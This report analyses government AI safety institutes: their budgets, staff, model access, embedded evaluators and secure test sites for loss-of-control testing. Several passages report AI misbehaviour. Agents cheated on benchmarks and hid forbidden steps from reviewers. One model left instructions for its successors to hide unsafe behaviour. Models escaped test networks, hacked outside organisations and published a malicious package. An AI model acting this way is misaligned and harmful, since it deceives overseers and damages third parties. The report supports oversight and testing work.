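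The EU's contracts cover loss of control explicitly, but they mainly help the AI Office test models and enforce its rules. Singapore's centre grew out of research on privacy and trust in data. Neither is a close substitute for a fund for research into new ways to align models.

### Whether grants can work in time

When AISI launched the Alignment Project, Irving said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Grants are slow compared with AI progress. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, close to METR's rate for software, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/4) = 8 during a one-year grant and 64 over the ELLIS Institute's two years. The Alignment Project took seven months from launch to awards, so at that rate, models at the end of a one-year project would handle tasks about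 27 times as long as when the grant was first advertised.

These figures show that a method designed for today's agents may have to work on agents that run for far longer between human checks. They do not show that alignment becomes eight times harder each year, because the time horizon is measured on well-defined tasks, mostly in software and hacking, and an agent that can work for eight hours is not eight times as dangerous as one that can work for an hour. The time horizon also does not measure how quickly a given finding goes out of date. Bergemann and colleagues' result will hold for any model that fits its assumptions, but a dataset that measures evaluation awareness in 2026 models may be useless by 2028.

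The delay between a good idea and its use may matter more than the length of the grant. Researchers have worked since at least 2016 on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems with limited human attention, including systems that outperform people at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Control research has moved into use faster. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues proposed protocols for restraining untrustworthy models in 2023, and *Comprehension Audits* reports that people already apply control techniques to working agents. Part of the difference is probably that control methods can be added around an existing model.

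A simple calculation shows how much delay costs. Suppose that dangerous systems could arrive at any time, with an average wait of m years, and that a project takes L years to produce something developers use. The chance that it arrives in time is

P = e^(−L/m)

If the average wait for dangerous AI is three years, a one-year project has a 72% chance of finishing in time and a five-year project has a 19% chance. The slower project would have to be almost four times as useful to be worth the same money. If the average wait is 15 years, the chances are 94% and 72%, and the slower project needs to be only 1.3 times as useful. People therefore often disagree about basic alignment research because they expect dangerous AI to arrive at different times.

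By the same formula, if the average wait is three years, cutting six months from grant administration raises any project's chance of being in time by 18%. AISI could save some of that time by keeping a standing list of reviewers and accepting proposals all year instead of in a single round.

### When AI agents do the research

AI may also speed up research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

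The study scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on a benchmark:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. A method that did nothing on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, which discouraged the agents from concentrating on the easiest one. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

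The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures after spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. In 30 further runs, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

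The agents' advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests. The human researchers had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison is not direct.

The cost difference is harder to dismiss. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each in model use, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the chips used to train the small models, but even at several times the price, a funder would get 150 tested methods for little more than the cost of a few untested ideas from human researchers.

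This makes it less valuable to fund people to work on problems that already have good benchmarks. A funder that receives a proposal to spend a year reducing sycophancy in small models should now ask why agents could not do most of the work in a week. Computing power becomes more valuable because it limits how many methods the agents can try. The Alignment Project already offers computing power and credits, and could make them a larger part of each award. Resolution has gone further and expects most of its impact to come from automation.

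But somebody first has to build good benchmarks. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by imitating the benchmark in their training data or by hiding a forbidden step from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues could catch this because they had rules to check the code against and a hidden test, but many of the questions that matter most for loss of control have neither.

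*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) concentrates on those questions. To decide whether the next model is safe, for instance, someone has to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the real one. Splitting such a question into smaller parts does not always help, because experts may disagree about the parts too. Errors in different experiments may also be related. If five experiments each have a 20% chance of missing a danger and their errors are independent, all five will miss it only 0.03% of the time. If they share the same flaw, all five will miss the danger 20% of the time. AI agents from the same family may well share flaws, and a thousand experiments would then give people far more confidence than they should have.

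It is therefore still worth giving people grants for work that depends on judgement, such as designing tests, checking the agents' results and deciding which questions to ask. Even Resolution, which is betting on automation, says it is not confident that the approach will work in time.

### Basic research and shared assumptions

The usual argument for basic research, that it produces benefits nobody can plan, is weak if dangerous AI is three years away on average, because those benefits come late. Resolution, whose founders favour theory, concedes that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train their most capable models.

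A better argument is that developers may all be wrong about the same thing. Resolution's founders believe that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They have an interest in saying so because they are raising money for the alternative, but OpenAI makes a similar point against its own interest. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company wants to support approaches that people can pursue outside the leading developers, and Business Today quotes the company as wanting research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

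Outside researchers can do useful work of this kind in less than ten years. Baines and colleagues tested a method that developers rely on, using models anyone can download, and found that 164 contrary examples could undo it. Their paper came out seven months after AISI announced its first awards. A developer could have run the same experiment, but its staff had less reason to look for the weakness and no obligation to publish it. Funders worried about time could favour projects like this one and support a smaller number of long theoretical projects, whose results would matter most if dangerous systems arrive later than the earliest forecasts predict.

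## Money and staff

Grants pay for research outside government, but an institute that tests models itself needs its own staff and a budget it can rely on. AISI has about £66 million a year (about $89 million). Its American counterpart has $10 million, or about $15 million including a loan.

### What governments spend

A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint calls Britain's AISI the best-funded agency of its kind and puts its technical staff at more than 100. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in mid-2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI employed about 100 people, CAISI employed about 30.

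Other governments have mostly announced multi-year totals. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years in its 2024 federal budget. The Australian government committed A$29.9 million to the institute it opened in 2026. The European Commission said in 2024 that the EU AI Office would employ more than 140 people, but these include lawyers and policy specialists who enforce the AI Act.

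The Indian Express reports that China, France, India and Japan have also formed institutes. South Korea has one too. The Japanese and South Korean institutes are part of larger technology agencies, so their spending is hard to separate from the agencies' spending.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | About £66m a year | Over 100 technical staff | September 2026 | Mint |
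| CAISSI (US) | $10m a year, or about $15m with a loan | About 30 (estimate) | Mid-2026 | Transformer |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | Over 140 planned | 2024 | European Commission |
| Canadian institute | C$10m a year on average | – | 2024 | Federal budget |
| Australian institute | A$29.9m in total | – | 2025 | Australian government |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50m in total | – | 2022 | Singaporean government |

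None of these bodies works only on loss of control. AISI also studies chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people, so only part of the money in the table goes to work on loss of control.

### Reconciling the British figures

Several published figures for AISI are larger because they cover more than one year. Mint reports that the government granted the institute £240 million in 2025. At £66 million a year, that would last about 3.6 years, which fits a three- or four-year settlement. In spring 2026, The Indian Express gave a total of £360 million, which probably counts all funding since 2023, with about £120 million for the early years and £240 million for the later ones.

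In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, worth $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is not the difference between £240 million and £360 million, because the £360 million figure appeared months before the announcement. If £360 million was a running total, the new money raises it to £480 million.

The period covered by AISI's new £120 million is unclear. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) specifies three years for another body, the AI Economics Institute, but gives no period for AISI. Spread evenly over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget by 60%, from £66 million to £106 million. Over five years, the annual budget would be £90 million. Until the government states the period, £66 million is the safer annual figure to use.

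AISI receives less than a third of the new security money. techUK's *Budget Bytes* puts the Budget's total for AI security at more than £415 million, and the largest item is £165 million for biosecurity. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The unit's work is more closely related to loss of control than most of the package, since it would presumably handle an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

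### What Congress has approved

Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI had received the same amount in each of the previous two years.

CAISI also obtained a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps federal agencies upgrade their computer systems. The loan adds $5 million a year for two years. It is a poor basis for permanent jobs, because the money runs out and borrowers normally have to repay it.

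Published comparisons also disagree because of the loan. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which is right if one includes the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's.

In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate act. Even the full six-year total of $120 million would be less than Britain added for AISI in a single Budget.

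The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call, he said it was not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer gives a procedural reason, which may also be true: a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, said he supported more money but did not want the funding level to endanger the bill. A month later, Obernolte still said that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year, though he described this as a rough estimate.

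The White House has requested more for 2027 than H.R. 9363 would authorise. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) says the request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million. The difference seems to arise because Gates and Szakal count an inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme as CAISI's. But the same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, although two-thirds of that cut comes from one-off projects ending. The increase for CAISI would not necessarily pay for tests of loss of control. The uses Gates and Szakal list include cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress.

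Congress had provided none of the extra money by early November 2026, when ABC News reported that CAISSI still received $10 million a year. The House spending plan would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the White House requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year.

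If H.R. 9363 does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Their prospects may be better then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November election and that members of both parties have formed a House caucus on AI safety. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million.

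### Recruiting against the developers

Few people know how to test the newest models, and developers can pay them far more than a government can. AISI pays its staff, other than senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). The Indian Express reports that many of these staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The gap is very large, even though much of a package may be in shares that could lose their value.

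AISI has nevertheless hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from universities and British intelligence agencies. Some staff describe the job as a "tour of duty", a few years of public service midway through a career in industry. According to Mint, many are worried about the safety of new models and want governments to intervene more. AISI can also offer them early access to models that few outsiders see. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff also have some influence, as Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI.

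Short stays are expensive, however. Suppose staff stay for two years on average and need six months to become fully useful. An institute of 120 people would then have to hire 60 a year, and a quarter of its payroll would go to people who were still learning. If staff stayed for four years on average, it would have to hire 30 a year, and that share would fall to an eighth.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress in July that he also wanted to bring talented people to CAISI for tours of duty, and that this would take more money. But CAISI's recent losses were due more to politics than to pay. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Under his successor, Chris Fall, CAISI signed new testing agreements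 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. In July, International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026) reported that CAISI's head had resigned after three months. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in.

The effect on recruitment may be larger than the loss of two directors. A researcher who leaves a developer for CAISI now has to consider that they could lose the job if the president falls out with their former employer. If past work for a developer can end an appointment, the government loses access to many of the people who know how these models are built.

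AISI has also lost staff, including its chief scientist and the members of its alignment team who left to found Resolution. Adam Beaumont has been its interim director since September 2025. He was previously a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

The American budget process makes hiring slower still. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 new posts but counts them as only 25 full-time workers in the first year, which implies that the average new employee would work for about nine months. Hiring may take even longer than this implies, because a manager cannot safely offer somebody a job before Congress has approved the money, and congressional negotiators published their deal for fiscal year 2026 more than three months after that year had begun. H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" that the centre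 could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too.

Security clearance is another obstacle. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for tests in classified settings, where staff need clearance. Getting it can take months, and the United States rarely grants it to foreigners, who make up a large share of AI researchers. AISI also works with intelligence agencies, but it has hired some foreigners for important jobs, including Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

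### What a full testing programme would cost

One way to check Obernolte's $100 million is to draw up a rough budget for an institute that tests every major model release for loss-of-control risk and runs its own research. AISI studied more than 30 models in its first two years, and developers now release models more often, so 20 releases a year is a reasonable assumption.

The institute might need 120 people. About 35 would run tests and build new ones, 15 would work on elicitation, 40 would do research, and 30 would handle engineering, security and management. As a guide to cost, NIST has requested $16.05 million for 34 posts, or about $472,000 for each, including equipment and overheads as well as pay.

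The cost of running the models depends on how rare a failure the institute wants to rule out. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above p takes about 3/p clean runs. If there are R releases, K kinds of task and a price of c per run, then

annual cost of runs = R × K × (3/p) × c

This example assumes that each run costs $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run did on the Zero Energy range. The institute tests each model on five kinds of task and wants to rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 runs without a failure for each kind.

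| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and overheads | 120 posts × $472,000 | $56.6m |
| Propensity tests | 20 releases × 5 kinds of task × 3,000 runs × $168 | $50.4m |
| Capability tests | 20 releases × 200 tasks × 10 runs × $168 | $6.7m |
| Timing human experts | 200 tasks × 3 experts × 8 hours × $150 | $0.7m |
| AI agents for research | 500 two-day projects × $960 | $0.5m |
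| Total | | $115m |

The hourly rate for experts and the price of the AI agents come from Anthropic's study of automated alignment research. The numbers of people, tasks and projects are assumptions. The total excludes secure buildings, chips for training experiments and grants to outside researchers. A programme the size of the Alignment Project would add about $36 million.

Staff and model runs each account for about half of the programme's cost. CAISSI's $15 million would pay for about an eighth of the programme, and the White House's request for about a quarter. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would pay for 42 people and no model runs. Obernolte's $100 million would nearly cover the whole programme. AISI's current budget is about $26 million short of the cost, and AISI has other risks to study. If AISI receives the October money over three years, it will have about $142 million a year and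 could afford the programme but would have little left for its other work.

The total depends heavily on the failure rate the institute wants to rule out. The programme would cost about $70 million to rule out rates above 1 in 100, but $569 million to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, far more than any published budget for a testing institute.

The price of a run matters just as much. An attack on a simulated company network takes many hours. Most tests of a model's tendencies would be shorter, so they would cost less. At $10 a run, the propensity tests in the example would cost $3 million instead of $50.4 million, and staff would be by far the largest expense. A smaller programme is also possible. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and it had received roughly $26 million by then. The evaluations therefore cost at most about $650,000 each on average, even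 if CAISI spent all of that money on them. They may have been much less thorough than the ones in the example.

Developers could also supply the runs for free. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models, twice what the government is spending on the lab. Credits on that scale would halve the cost of the example, but they would let developers decide how much testing the institute can do.

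Higher pay, however, could raise the cost. If the institute had to pay its 40 researchers $2 million each, it would need roughly another $72 million a year. AISI's staff are willing to accept lower pay, which saves the British government a great deal of money, but another country cannot count on finding people who will do the same.

### Comparisons with other spending

ABC News contrasts CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets safety standards. The agency's 2024 budget was about $1.3 billion, well over 100 times CAISSI's appropriation, although more than half of it went to the states as grants. A closer comparison is NIST's own research on fires and the resilience of buildings, which has $51 million in 2026, about five times CAISSI's appropriation.

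AISI's budget also looks small beside developers' spending. Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing to safety in its sample week. At that share, a developer that spent $10 billion on research computing would spend $600 million of it on safety, nearly seven times AISI's annual budget.

These ratios do not show how much a testing institute should get. Road accidents kill tens of thousands of Americans every year, so officials can check whether a new standard saves lives and spend accordingly, but they cannot do this for a disaster that has not happened. An institute also does not train its own large models, and it can learn a lot about a developer's model for a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on it. The budget above is a better guide because it starts from the tests, though many of its numbers are guesses.

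### Sharing the cost between countries

Most of the work in the example needs to be done only once, because people in every country use the same models. If ten governments each built such an institute, they would spend $1.15 billion a year and repeat many of the same tests. If they instead jointly funded one institute, and each kept ten people at home to interpret the results for its ministers, they would spend about $162 million a year. That is $16 million per country, which is close to CAISSI's current funding.

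Countries without large developers have good reason to contribute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that a rogue OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Australia bore some of the harm from a training run it could not have inspected. But each government also benefits if the others pay, so a shared institute would face the same free-rider problem as developers' safety research.

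So far governments have shared knowledge more than money, both through the international network and directly. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. In November 2026 Britain offered AISI's expertise to other governments. This could save a new institute years of trial and error at little financial cost to Britain, but it takes the time of people who are hard to replace. If AISI lent ten of its 100 or so technical staff, it would lose about a tenth of its own capacity.

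The United States may already benefit from British work. CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and testing. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several recent models credit AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and do not credit CAISI with any. This is weak evidence about CAISI's work, because a centre that tests for national security threats may keep its findings secret.

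However, countries can share results only for models they are allowed to test. Developers choose which governments may test their unreleased models, and in 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. A government that closed its own laboratory and relied on a foreign one could lose its only source of test results in a political dispute.

A shared test can also mislead everyone who relies on it. For example, AISI's mistake in setting up the network would have affected any country relying on Zero Energy. A second institute could guard against this by repeating a sample of the tests. In the example above, repeating a tenth of the runs would cost about $5.7 million a year, plus staff.

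## Model access, computing power and secure test sites

Even an institute with enough money and staff cannot test a model that its developer will not share. It also needs enough computing power to run the model as many times as its tests require while it has access, and a secure site where the model cannot reach anyone outside.

### Levels of access

Outside testers' access can range from using the public product to working inside the company. Each level of access helps answer a different question about loss of control.

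| Level of access | What testers can use | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What any customer can buy | Does the model overstep its instructions with the normal safeguards on? |
| Early access | A version from before the release | Is there a danger that the developer should fix first? |
| No safeguards | A version without the filters that block dangerous requests | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
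| Reasoning records | The unedited text a model writes while it works | Did the model break a limit knowingly, and did it suspect a test? |
| Internal models | Unreleased models and versions saved during training | Is a dangerous model already running inside the company? |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the model | Is the model hiding an ability, or recognising tests without writing so? |
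| Staff inside the company | Internal records, tools and conversations | Would the company notice a model escaping control, and stop it? |

Early access gives a developer time to fix problems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The public may still learn the results late. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but the findings came out two weeks after the model went on the market, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

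Reasoning records help to explain why a model did something. In July, investigators found concerns about an automated grader in the records of the agents attacking Hugging Face. With only the network logs, the investigators would probably have seen the attack as a simple search for answers.

Testers who have a model's weights can train it further to see whether a hidden ability appears, or study its internal activity. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by running such experiments on its own machines and sharing only the results.

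Some questions are about the developer more than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether a developer's monitoring covers every place where it uses a model, and how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. No test of a model would have revealed that OpenAI's staff would let a run continue after the alert of 27 June.

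### AISI's access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access. According to The Indian Express, AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

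AISI published its results six days after the model was announced, though it may have had access to the model for longer. It could work quickly only because it had already built its tests. The model completed one of these, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. AISI could run several attempts at once and compare the results with those of older models. Building a new test for an unexpected behaviour would have taken much longer.

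AISI could name Mythos Preview and publish how often it succeeded. It could not publish everything it knew, because it withholds its most sensitive methods and its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. Its researchers also receive no information about how leading models are trained. They could therefore measure how well the model attacked a network, but had little basis for judging whether its training had given it dangerous tendencies or whether Anthropic was using it safely.

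This access depends on goodwill, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

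The White House reversed its decision in October, and AISI regained access after 17 days. At 20 major releases a year, a new model appears about every 18 days, so AISI could easily have missed one in that time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will get early access and should develop work that does not depend on it.

### Models used only inside a company

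A developer's staff use its newest models first, sometimes without the usual safeguards and with the models able to access the company's code and computers. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. Either could happen long before the developer offers the model to customers.

Some models never go on sale. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered it. Testers need access to these models before the company starts using them widely.

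Researchers may also need records from training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who saw only the finished model could easily have missed this.

Internal models can be months ahead of public ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. By early November, the company's internal models were speeding up its research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Testers who wait for a release miss more when internal models improve faster.

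Developers have shown that they can share such models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models for a one-month exercise, along with the models' unedited reasoning. But METR is a non-profit, and the companies took part voluntarily.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month, agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

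In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows each evaluator's agreed work and the main restriction on it.

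| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | More limited access and publication rights than METR |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
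| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

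OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will see unedited reasoning and many records of earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refuses.

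Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can ask to talk to more employees, but if someone not on the approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

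These restrictions matter because employees often know where to look. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate evidence. Employees may also be afraid to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, two of whom believe the reason was their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

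Deep access also does not guarantee that the public can check the findings. METR reached its conclusions freely in its study of Anthropic's research speed, which predates the September pledge and is separate from it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. A government institute with security clearance could check the unredacted version.

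The two companies have not named any government institute as an evaluator, although Mint quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that AISI would be a good candidate. Public money has therefore not yet bought this level of access. Placing a team of six at each of four developers would take 24 people, equal to about a quarter of AISI's technical staff. At the $472,000 per post that NIST has requested, they would cost about $11 million a year, more than CAISI's entire appropriation.

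### Computing power and time

A hard test can cost little to run. At median prices, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, cost roughly $6,700 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, according to TRT Haber.

Building the test was much more expensive than running it. It took five months, and at NIST's rate, even one person working for that long would cost about $197,000, nearly 30 times as much as the runs.

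Tests of a model's tendencies are different because they need so many runs. Time may then be a tighter limit than money. The number of agents an institute has to run at once is

agents at once = number of runs × hours per run / hours available

Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. If each run takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and the institute has the model for two weeks, it would need to keep about 138 agents running at all times, each on its own copy of the network. The runs would use about 219 billion tokens in total. Developers usually limit how fast a customer can use a model, so the institute would have to negotiate a higher limit as well as pay for the tokens.

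Studying a company from the inside takes more staff time than computing power. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At NIST's rate, that much work would cost a government about $250,000. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing.

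Public supercomputers are of limited help in studying models whose weights are secret, because the developers run those models on machines they control. They are more useful for research on models that anyone can download. In Britain, researchers can apply to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot, which NSF started in 2024, gives researchers computing power from public agencies and companies. Alignment Project grants can include cloud computing and credits for commercial models, so grant holders can study both downloadable models and those with secret weights.

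### Tests that reached real organisations

In a hacking test, a model is told to break into computers. If the test network is accidentally connected to the internet, the model may break into computers outside the test. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that this had happened with its Claude models. According to Tom's Guide, the models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and then got into the systems of outside organisations.

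Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model were responsible for the breaches. Mythos 5 also put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems ran it. The misconfigured tests went back to April, at least three months before the disclosure.

Models from Meta and Google also reached real organisations during misconfigured tests in 2026, in both cases through the contractor Irregular. A developer that hires a contractor relies on the contractor's network as well as its own, and a mistake in the contractor's network can affect several developers.

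Public institutes make mistakes too. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access in the July runs that led to 19 unsanctioned actions. In Zero Energy, the error was in a router. According to Help Net Security, it let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and so bypass the outer defences. No outsider was at risk, but the error remained after five months of work and a review by the NCSC.

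Anthropic responded by halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It also brought in METR to investigate. These are sensible first steps, although a pause helps only if the network is safer when testing resumes.

### What a secure test site needs

A test site must be strong enough to withstand the behaviour it is meant to detect. If a model tries to escape in a fraction p of runs, the chance of at least one attempt in n runs is

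1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of behaving dangerously in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in 3,000 independent runs is 95%. A test large enough to find a rare dangerous behavior will therefore probably trigger it, so a gap in network security that did no harm in ten runs may be disastrous in 3,000.

The test site's network should have no route to the internet unless a test cannot work without one. Testers can copy in the software that agents need before the test begins. The server that supplies this software needs the same protection as the outer boundary, because OpenAI's agents escaped through such a server. Before each series of tests, a separate team should attack the site from the inside to look for mistakes like the one in AISI's router.

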